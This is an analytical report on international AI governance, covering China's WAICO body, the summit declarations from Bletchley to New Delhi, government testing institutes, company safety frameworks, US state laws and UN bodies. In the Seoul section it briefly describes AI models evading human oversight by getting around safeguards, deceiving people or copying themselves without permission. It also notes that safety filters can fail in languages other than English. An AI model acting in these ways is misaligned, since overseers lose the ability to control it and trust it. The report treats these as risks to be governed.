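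The less generous view is that China is building an organisation it can lead. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and ratified the agreement first. Its developers also earn little from text-based AI at home and increasingly depend on foreign customers. If WAICO's technical standards suit Chinese chips and models, switching suppliers will be more expensive for members that adopt them. Members could also come to share Beijing's view of AI safety, in which controlling political content matters more than preventing catastrophe.

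China might not keep its technology open either. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that officials were considering tighter export controls on the most advanced Chinese models. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing model weights, so the plans may have been narrow or still disputed within the government. Even so, a country that builds its hospitals' software on Chinese models could face the same problem as Anthropic's foreign customers, although it would keep any weights it had already downloaded.

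Graylin concludes that China intends WAICO to set standards and make members dependent on it before the UN agrees on anything binding, but that its programme for developing countries closely matches a fund the UN has proposed. The stated programme is useful and fairly ordinary assistance. China's influence will depend on unsettled matters, such as who drafts the standards and who pays the staff.

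### The states that stayed away

No major Western democracy signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counted official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference, so many governments attended without joining. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

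The group includes Brazil and Indonesia, large democracies with close Western ties, so it is not just a club of China's political allies. Britain, Germany and France are absent, although all three joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015. They joined the bank against American advice, because membership gave them votes and their companies a chance of contracts. WAICO has less to offer a rich country that already has its own models and a place in the G7 or the OECD. Joining would also mean helping a rival shape technical standards.

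The absence of the United States matters most for safety, because its government has authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and cannot be bound by an agreement it has not joined. Graylin recommends that Western governments seek observer status and take part in technical work on evaluating models. Observers would take on few obligations and might steer WAICO towards shared safety tests, but their presence would also lend credibility to standards that China may largely write.

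## The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States stayed out of WAICO, but it endorsed the same text as China at two of the four global AI summits between 2023 and early 2026. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, both governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In New Delhi in February 2026, both endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". China did not join the most detailed text from the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the text from the Paris summit in February 2025.

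### Bletchley: one text for Washington and Beijing

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to the first summit despite objections from members of his party. The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the summit's opening day, so officials had settled the wording before ministers began their talks. Twenty-eight states and the EU endorsed it, and New Zealand joined a year later.

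*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories were concerned about misuse and problems in controlling such models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The strongest verb in the declaration is "resolve". The signatories resolved to cooperate more closely to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and the words "as appropriate" let each government decide whether to act. They said developers had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Approaches could also differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration does not state that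 it is non-binding, but its wording is so loose that a breach would be hard to identify.

This vagueness helps explain how the United States and China could both sign. The declaration does not mention military AI or export controls, although Washington had tightened its chip controls on China two weeks earlier. Neither government had to delay a model or open a laboratory to inspection, so signing gave the other side no advantage. The declaration also discusses helping developing countries build AI capacity, which suited China's diplomacy.

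The British hosts discussed testing with a smaller group on the second day. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists the leaders of ten states, the EU and ten technology companies and laboratories as participants, but not China. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an agreement that governments would test the next generation of models before release. China, which had helped to describe the danger, was therefore not part of the testing plan.

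### Seoul: more detail, without China

The same ten states and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul on 21 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) presents safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. On safety research, the leaders promised only to "strive to promote cooperation". They also called for protecting democratic values, which China would have found awkward to endorse.

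The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU approved a second statement, which has the most precise wording on severe risk of any summit text. The ministers recognised that such risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. They said severe risks could also come from a model that evades human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Researchers can design a test for whether a model copies itself, which they could hardly do for Bletchley's "issues of control".

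The ministers also planned to work out thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries would develop proposals over the following months. The ministers hoped to have these ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

The ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" on the thresholds. They used their firmest language mostly for other matters. They "resolve" to support future scientific reports on AI risk and are "committed" to easier access to AI resources and to AI education.

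China attended the ministerial meeting but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China may have been reluctant to endorse a plan for safety institutes to share test data, since the governments building that partnership were mostly American allies. The statement's description of the danger was probably not the main obstacle, because China's own voluntary safety framework contained a similar warning four months later. At the same summit, 16 companies made separate safety promises.

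### What the testing institutes can require

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and ministers told the UK Parliament that it was the first in the world. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier that year. At the time of the Seoul summit, the UK government noted that the United States, Japan and Singapore had launched their own institutes.

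The leaders in Seoul announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network" of such bodies. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya as an additional member and without China. Its members were to compare test methods, share information about models and make their work compatible. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit.

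Most of these institutes cannot compel developers to cooperate. The British institute has no statutory power to access a model, order a fix or delay a release. It can test what a company chooses to provide, publish its findings and warn ministers. Singh and colleagues describe the institutes' current work as seeking voluntary commitments, contributing to international standards and testing for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats.

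Developers have some reason to cooperate anyway. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company cannot easily get elsewhere, and a company may prefer to learn of a dangerous fault before its customers do. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result can refuse access, and those most likely to refuse may have the models that most need testing.

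The EU is the main exception in the network because the AI Act gives its AI Office enforcement powers. Elsewhere, an institute's findings have practical effect when another authority is willing to act on them. For example, when the American centre, CAISI, tested the safeguards on Fable 5, only the Commerce Department could decide whether the model stayed offline.

### The International AI Safety Report

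The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report on frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, led the work. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. A second edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

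Some 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio and the other writers had the final say over its content. The report reviews research on what general-purpose models can do, what harm they might cause and how well existing safeguards work. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects on society, such as disruption of the labour market.

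The International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments but did not recommend policies. A government that acts on thin, early evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but one that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared when harm occurs. The dilemma is more severe for AI than for many technologies because AI capabilities can improve faster than researchers can study them.

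Developers don't have to give the report's writers data or follow its findings. The writers rely largely on published research, so they may miss dangerous results that a company has kept private. The report is mainly useful because governments that disagree about regulation can start from the same account of the evidence.

### Two refusals in Paris

President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Narendra Modi chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. Fifty-eight states, including China, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. (The Paris Declaration on AI safety of November 2026 is a different document.)

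The statement has no sentence on severe risk. Its signatories praised the work of the two earlier summits and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (mostly false or misleading content). In their strongest wording, they reaffirmed a commitment made at the United Nations to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Four months earlier, Csernatoni (2024) had predicted in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that the Paris summit would play down safety in favour of economic growth.

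The United States did not sign. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector", according to New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. That concern does not fully explain the refusal, because the statement imposed no regulations. Nawar (2026), in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, argues that the US government feared the statement could lead to international constraints later.

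Later American remarks fit that explanation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), President Trump's science adviser complained that the UN dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He also criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity". The Paris signatories had backed the UN dialogue and put inclusion and sustainability in the title of their statement.

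Britain objected that the statement "did not provide clarity on global governance", as Singh and colleagues quote it, and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. Vance, by contrast, wanted to talk less about AI's dangers.

Britain's explanation is hard to reconcile with its endorsement of the New Delhi declaration a year later. That text is no clearer on global governance and does not discuss threats to national security. The United States signed in New Delhi but not in Paris, where Britain would have had to break with its closest ally to sign. This may have influenced Britain more than the wording did, though British officials did not give it as their reason.

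### Why Washington and Beijing endorsed New Delhi

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 states as endorsing the New Delhi declaration, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Early press reports gave lower totals because governments were still joining. India held back the text for a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026).

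In the passage closest to severe risk, the signatories note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The text does not mention frontier models. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and most of the verbs are "recognize" or "take note", which in diplomatic language need not mean approval. The firmest phrase is that the participants "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", a commitment that would be hard for any government to break.

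Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He did not explain in his speech why the United States would endorse the declaration, but little in the text conflicts with his position. It promises respect for national sovereignty, does not mention the United Nations and describes its initiatives as voluntary. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) concludes that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. Nawar largely agrees.

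China's reasons also have to be inferred. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the head of China's delegation, Vice Minister Chen Jiachang, spoke about cooperation on governance and the benefits of open-source AI. The declaration supports open-source applications and cheaper access to AI for all countries, which Chinese developers of open models can help supply. Refusing it would have set China against many of the developing countries it hoped to attract to WAICO. China nonetheless sent a smaller delegation than it had sent to Paris, perhaps because the summit coincided with the Chinese New Year.

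The European Commission directly contradicted Kratsios in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), presenting the EU's endorsement as a way to strengthen global AI governance. Each side could read its own policy into the declaration because the drafters had left out what the two sides disagreed on.

### Whether weaker wording brought more signatures

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of states endorsing the summit declaration more than tripled, and the warning of catastrophic harm disappeared from the text. Critics of the summits suspect that the hosts removed the warning to get more states to endorse it.

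| Text | Endorsed by | Wording on severe risk | Strongest verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Resolve" to cooperate and, "as appropriate", act |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | None; a "broad range of risks" | "Will" include others in talks; only "strive" on safety research |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | "Resolve" to support reports; only "plan" on thresholds |
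| Paris, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | None; risks to "information integrity" | Reaffirmed a "commitment" to UN talks and a panel |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agency | None; "potential security aspects" | "Remain committed" to shared aspirations |

There is some direct evidence of bargaining in New Delhi. One of the summit's working groups proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of tools for testing AI systems. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that it became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. The consultancy also notes that the final text omits the word "inclusivity", which had been central to Modi's speech, and attributes such changes to outside pressure. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the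 industry, told the news agency AFP that American support showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

The wording on security did not change during the extra day India allowed for signatures. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) includes a draft dated 10 February that already had the same security paragraph and the new name for the commons. Any concession on safety had been made by then, and the governments that joined at the last minute accepted a finished text.

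At the other summits, weaker wording did not consistently bring more signatures. The Seoul ministerial statement was more specific about severe risk than the Bletchley Declaration and had only one fewer state signatory overall, although China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign. The Paris statement was weaker on severe risk than either text, yet the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it.

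Which states endorsed each declaration also depended on who was invited. Bletchley was a small, invitation-only summit, while more than 100 countries sent delegations to New Delhi. Most of the additional states had no chance to accept or refuse the Bletchley warning. Of the 28 states that originally endorsed it, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India did not need to remove the word "catastrophic" to make the text acceptable to most of these states, because they had already endorsed a text containing it.

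A text can use the word "safe" and still win broad support. The Seoul leaders welcomed a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which all member states had adopted by consensus a few weeks before. The United States sponsored that resolution under President Biden, but by 2026 the Trump administration regarded talk of safety as an obstacle to innovation.

If negotiators in New Delhi weakened the text on frontier risk to win a signature, they therefore most likely did so to get the United States to sign. But India also wanted a summit about using AI for development, and it might have chosen a text with little on frontier risk even without American pressure. Drafts from 2025 could show whether American pressure or India's own priorities mattered more, because they would record what India proposed before other governments objected.

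### The organisers' case for a wider membership

Indian officials did not regard the change of subject as a loss. The public broadcaster's report, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), describes the endorsements as a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for economic growth and social good. Singh and colleagues, of the think tank Carnegie India, defend the change more fully, arguing that most countries will use AI models built by foreign companies and want a say in the rules. They add that if only the countries with leading developers set the agenda, those countries may protect their own advantage and neglect access to computing power, skills and local languages.

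This argument is serious because the main AI initiatives outside the UN leave out many countries. Some of the development agenda also improves safety. In New Delhi, 13 developers promised to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages. Such tests can find faults that English-only testing misses, because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous request in English may fail to block it in another language.

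The organisers could have widened the membership and still addressed severe risk. The Bletchley declaration contained both a warning of catastrophic harm and a passage on developing countries. A government that depends on foreign models has particular reason to care whether anyone has tested them, because it has little power over the companies that make them. The additional signatures do little to restrain frontier developers, most of which are in the United States and China.

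Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential". He saw value in governments making any commitments at all and wanted them to build on these with binding law. DGA Group found that the commons for testing tools, the declaration's most practical contribution to safety, had not yet opened to the public when the summit ended.

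## Safety commitments made by companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made commitments that went further than any government declaration of the time. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set limit. Twelve companies have published a framework, though some later weakened theirs. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish one.

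### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. Two leading Chinese developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign.

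The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered commitments. The first four set out how a company should deal with a dangerous model:

1. Assess the model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and monitor how close the model comes.
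3. Explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights.
4. Continue to develop or deploy the model only if the company judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve this, do not develop or deploy it at all.

The other four cover investment in safety, internal responsibilities, publication and the role of outsiders. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

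A company makes nearly all of these judgements itself. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the point where a model gives untrained people "substantial" help with a biological weapon. In a trial, 10% of volunteers complete a related planning task with a search engine, and 16% complete it with the model. The developer decides whether this increase of six percentage points is substantial. If it decides that it is, it can add a filter that blocks most dangerous requests and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can also change the threshold, as long as it publishes its reasons.

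The commitments give outsiders little say. Companies should set thresholds with input from their home governments, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text. The thresholds should also match relevant international agreements, but companies had little to match because the Paris statement set no thresholds. Each company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, so a company can comply by stating that it involves no outsiders.

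The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company whose best model is a year behind may therefore have no obligations for that model, even if the same abilities alarmed governments when they first appeared.

On Abbott and colleagues' scales, obligation is low because the text calls the commitments voluntary, and delegation is absent because nobody has authority to interpret or enforce them. Precision varies, since anyone can check whether a company published a framework by the deadline, but it is much harder to tell whether the company kept a model's risk below its thresholds, although the text says it "should be possible" to assess this.

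### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had already written a broader voluntary code for developers. The code grew out of the group's May 2023 summit in Hiroshima and lists 11 actions, including finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly and marking AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD added a framework for organisations to report how they follow the code.

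The first version of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework had 39 questions in seven areas. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues counted 24 reports as of late November 2025. Nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones, and three of the organisations had fewer than ten employees. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. A customer comparing two developers would often have found answers to different questions.

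According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. They can remove an organisation from the public list if it stops reporting, gives false information or acts contrary to its report, but someone else would usually have to discover the falsehood first.

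The OECD (2025) concluded from the first round of reports that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that reported. The evidence was the companies' own descriptions of their work, which limits what the reports can prove. The reports may still be useful inside a company. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants valued the exercise for coordinating staff and clarifying who was responsible for what.

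The OECD launched a simpler second version on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use them, and it takes account of AI agents. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the online retailer Zalando and the Paris transport operator RATP. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, though they can submit a report at any time.

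Wider participation may spread good habits, but a transport operator's report contains no information about the risks of frontier models. The G7 leaders gave the new version little attention. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the texts from the G7's June summit mentioned the Hiroshima process.

### How many companies published a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research group SaferAI, 2025) identified frameworks from 12 companies. It listed six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two other signatories, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list.

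At most 12 of the 20 signatories met the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. That count includes xAI, which had published only a draft by then and finished its framework in August. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. The companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty beyond criticism.

### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues also scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving a firm commitment a higher score than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers each scored different parts of the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

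Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means many companies could have scored much higher by using practices already in place elsewhere.

Companies scored lowest on the main Seoul promises. All 12 scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Companies did better on decision procedures, with ten of the 12 scoring at least 50%. They had generally stated who would decide on a release more clearly than the grounds for refusing one.

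The study judged documents instead of conduct and set a deliberately high standard, so its scores do not show that companies broke most of their promises. It compared them with aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their methods. A company with a detailed framework would score well even if it ignored that framework, and one with a thin framework would score badly even if its staff were careful. Conduct can fall short of written commitments, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting evaluation results, which it had promised to share. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

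### Evidence on what companies did

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do. It scores 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of promises, which seven of them made to the Biden administration in July 2023 and the other nine joined later. The average score was 52%. The top six companies, with at least 66% each, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

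Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of conduct. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public, so one that scored zero may still have protected its weights well. The Frontier Model Forum had also published technical guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have made its members better at documenting what they did.

The companies that signed first generally scored higher than those that signed two months later. Both groups signed more than 15 months before they were scored, so the researchers doubted that the extra time explained the gap. They suggested that the promises fit the first group's existing business practices better. If so, part of a high score reflects what a company would have done anyway.

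In a third assessment, the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, seven independent experts graded nine companies, according to Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. Anthropic ranked first overall and led in five of six areas. The index nonetheless found that companies had reversed earlier red lines and were failing on existential safety, meaning protection against the worst outcomes of advanced AI. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, which may influence what it chooses to grade, although outside experts assign the grades.

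### How companies loosened their frameworks

The Seoul commitments let a company change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found several changes that made the promises weaker or vaguer, without a clear justification.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to external testing | Vetted testers "may" receive unredacted publications |
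| xAI, warning the police | Notify them immediately | "May notify" them |
| Google DeepMind, models that speed up AI research | Progress well above the 2020–2024 rate, for example twice as fast | Progress well above "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, internal oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August no longer contained them. A draft is open to change, and xAI may have concluded that the thresholds measured the wrong thing. But under the Seoul text, companies are expected to give reasons, so that outsiders can tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

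The new version of Google DeepMind's safety commitments also lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. This can be reasonable in each case, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if every developer reasons this way, one careless release lowers the standard for the rest.

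The most important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards, but version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not achieve some of the security it had planned for later models. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to consider delaying development if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

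Anthropic's position resembles that of the state in the earlier example, which would accept a safety duty if its rival did but expects the rival to refuse. The argument is strongest where competitors would release a similar model within months. It also weakens other developers' case for restraint, because they now have less reason to expect Anthropic to stop.

Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, unlike the two companies above. The change was also less abrupt than it may seem, because the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The change is still hard to reconcile with the fourth Seoul commitment, which makes no exception for competitors' actions. The Seoul text lets a company's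 approach to its commitments evolve, but it does not clearly let the company drop a commitment.

### From promise to state law

California was the first US state to make safety frameworks compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

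The act also defines the danger more precisely than the Seoul text does. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act protects employees who report serious dangers. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may leave out.

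New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban when they agreed to bring the text closer to California's.

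Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The California and New York laws do not directly require developers to withhold a model whose risks are too high, which is the most demanding of the Seoul commitments. A developer might break the law by releasing a model that its own framework required it to withhold, but the release would probably be lawful if the framework left the decision to senior management.

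The maximum fines under both laws are too small to hurt a large developer. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. Under the AI Act, a company of that size could be fined 3% of its revenue. A state lawsuit could still do more damage than the fine by exposing internal documents and alarming customers. Congress may override the state laws, as the White House has proposed.

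### The same duty as a promise and as a law

The Seoul commitments and SB 53 can be compared directly on publishing a framework, which companies agreed to do voluntarily in Seoul and SB 53 requires by law. The EU's code of practice falls between them because it is voluntary but helps a company show that it complies with a binding law.

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Companies that chose to sign | Developers above both thresholds, if they are subject to Californian law |
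| Deadline | The Paris summit, February 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Changes | Public updates with reasons, no time limit | New text and reasons within 30 days |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | California's attorney general |
| Cost of not publishing | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Cost of breaking one's own framework | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law's clearest advantage is that a company cannot avoid it by declining to sign. It also requires large developers to give reasons for material changes to their frameworks, so they could no longer weaken them as quietly as xAI did in 2025. But a small developer with a dangerous model avoids the heaviest duties if its revenue is below the law's threshold. The computation threshold, like the one in Biden's order, can also miss a small but capable model.

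SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will let outside experts test every model" can be fined if it skips a test, while one that writes "we may invite outside experts" has committed to almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. They conclude that current frameworks are more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account. Californian regulators could reduce the problem by objecting to frameworks that omit items the statute lists, but the statute lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

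### Auditors and their limits

Outside auditors could help establish whether a company follows its framework, and companies have begun to accept them without a law requiring it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews. These promises are more exact than most in the summit texts, and outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have kept them.

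By contrast, the newest company pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, is general. It sets out ten principles for "responsible development" and followed a meeting with King Charles III. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories in December 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British–American relations, drafted the principles.

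Audits of safety commitments are less informative when the commitments are vague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that if reviewers grade a framework's commitments as written, the results will depend heavily on interpretation. Reviewers could instead start by turning each commitment into specific controls, as financial auditors do. For example, a promise to "protect model weights" might become a rule that two named employees must approve every transfer, and an auditor could then check the records of a sample of transfers.

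Even that would show only that the company followed its procedures. Before the 2026 change, Anthropic had committed to roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that the company had tested a model and filed the results without judging whether the model was safe to release. None of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

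## The United Nations resolutions, panel and dialogue

Company promises and summit declarations cover only the developers and states that join them. The United Nations can address all 193 of its members, but its General Assembly cannot order them to regulate AI. Since 2024 the Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI and created a scientific panel and an international forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Security Council can impose binding duties on states, but so far it has only discussed the risks of frontier models.

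### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, lets the Assembly discuss almost any international question and recommend action to states, but these recommendations are not legally binding. The Assembly has more power over the UN's own affairs, because it approves the budget and can create new bodies. It can therefore set up a panel of scientists, but it can only urge states to test AI models.

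States adopt many resolutions by consensus, meaning that no government asks for a vote. Some governments may dislike the text but prefer not to oppose it in public.

The two main AI resolutions of 2024 both passed this way. The American resolution, adopted in March, was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and called on states to avoid AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China's resolution, adopted in July, was on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. Each country supported the other's text. Neither resolution covers military AI or requires the United States or China to change a policy. China's text favoured a non-discriminatory business environment, an indirect criticism of American export controls, but did not call for the United States to lift any.

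A UN advisory body proposed the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, hoping that regular talks informed by such a panel would lead to a multilateral framework for AI. Later that month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they committed to creating both. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the proposed panel to existing ones on climate change and atomic radiation.

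### Resolution 79/325

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed, and the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025. It sets up a panel of 40 experts, who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish a yearly report, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Military uses of AI are outside its scope.

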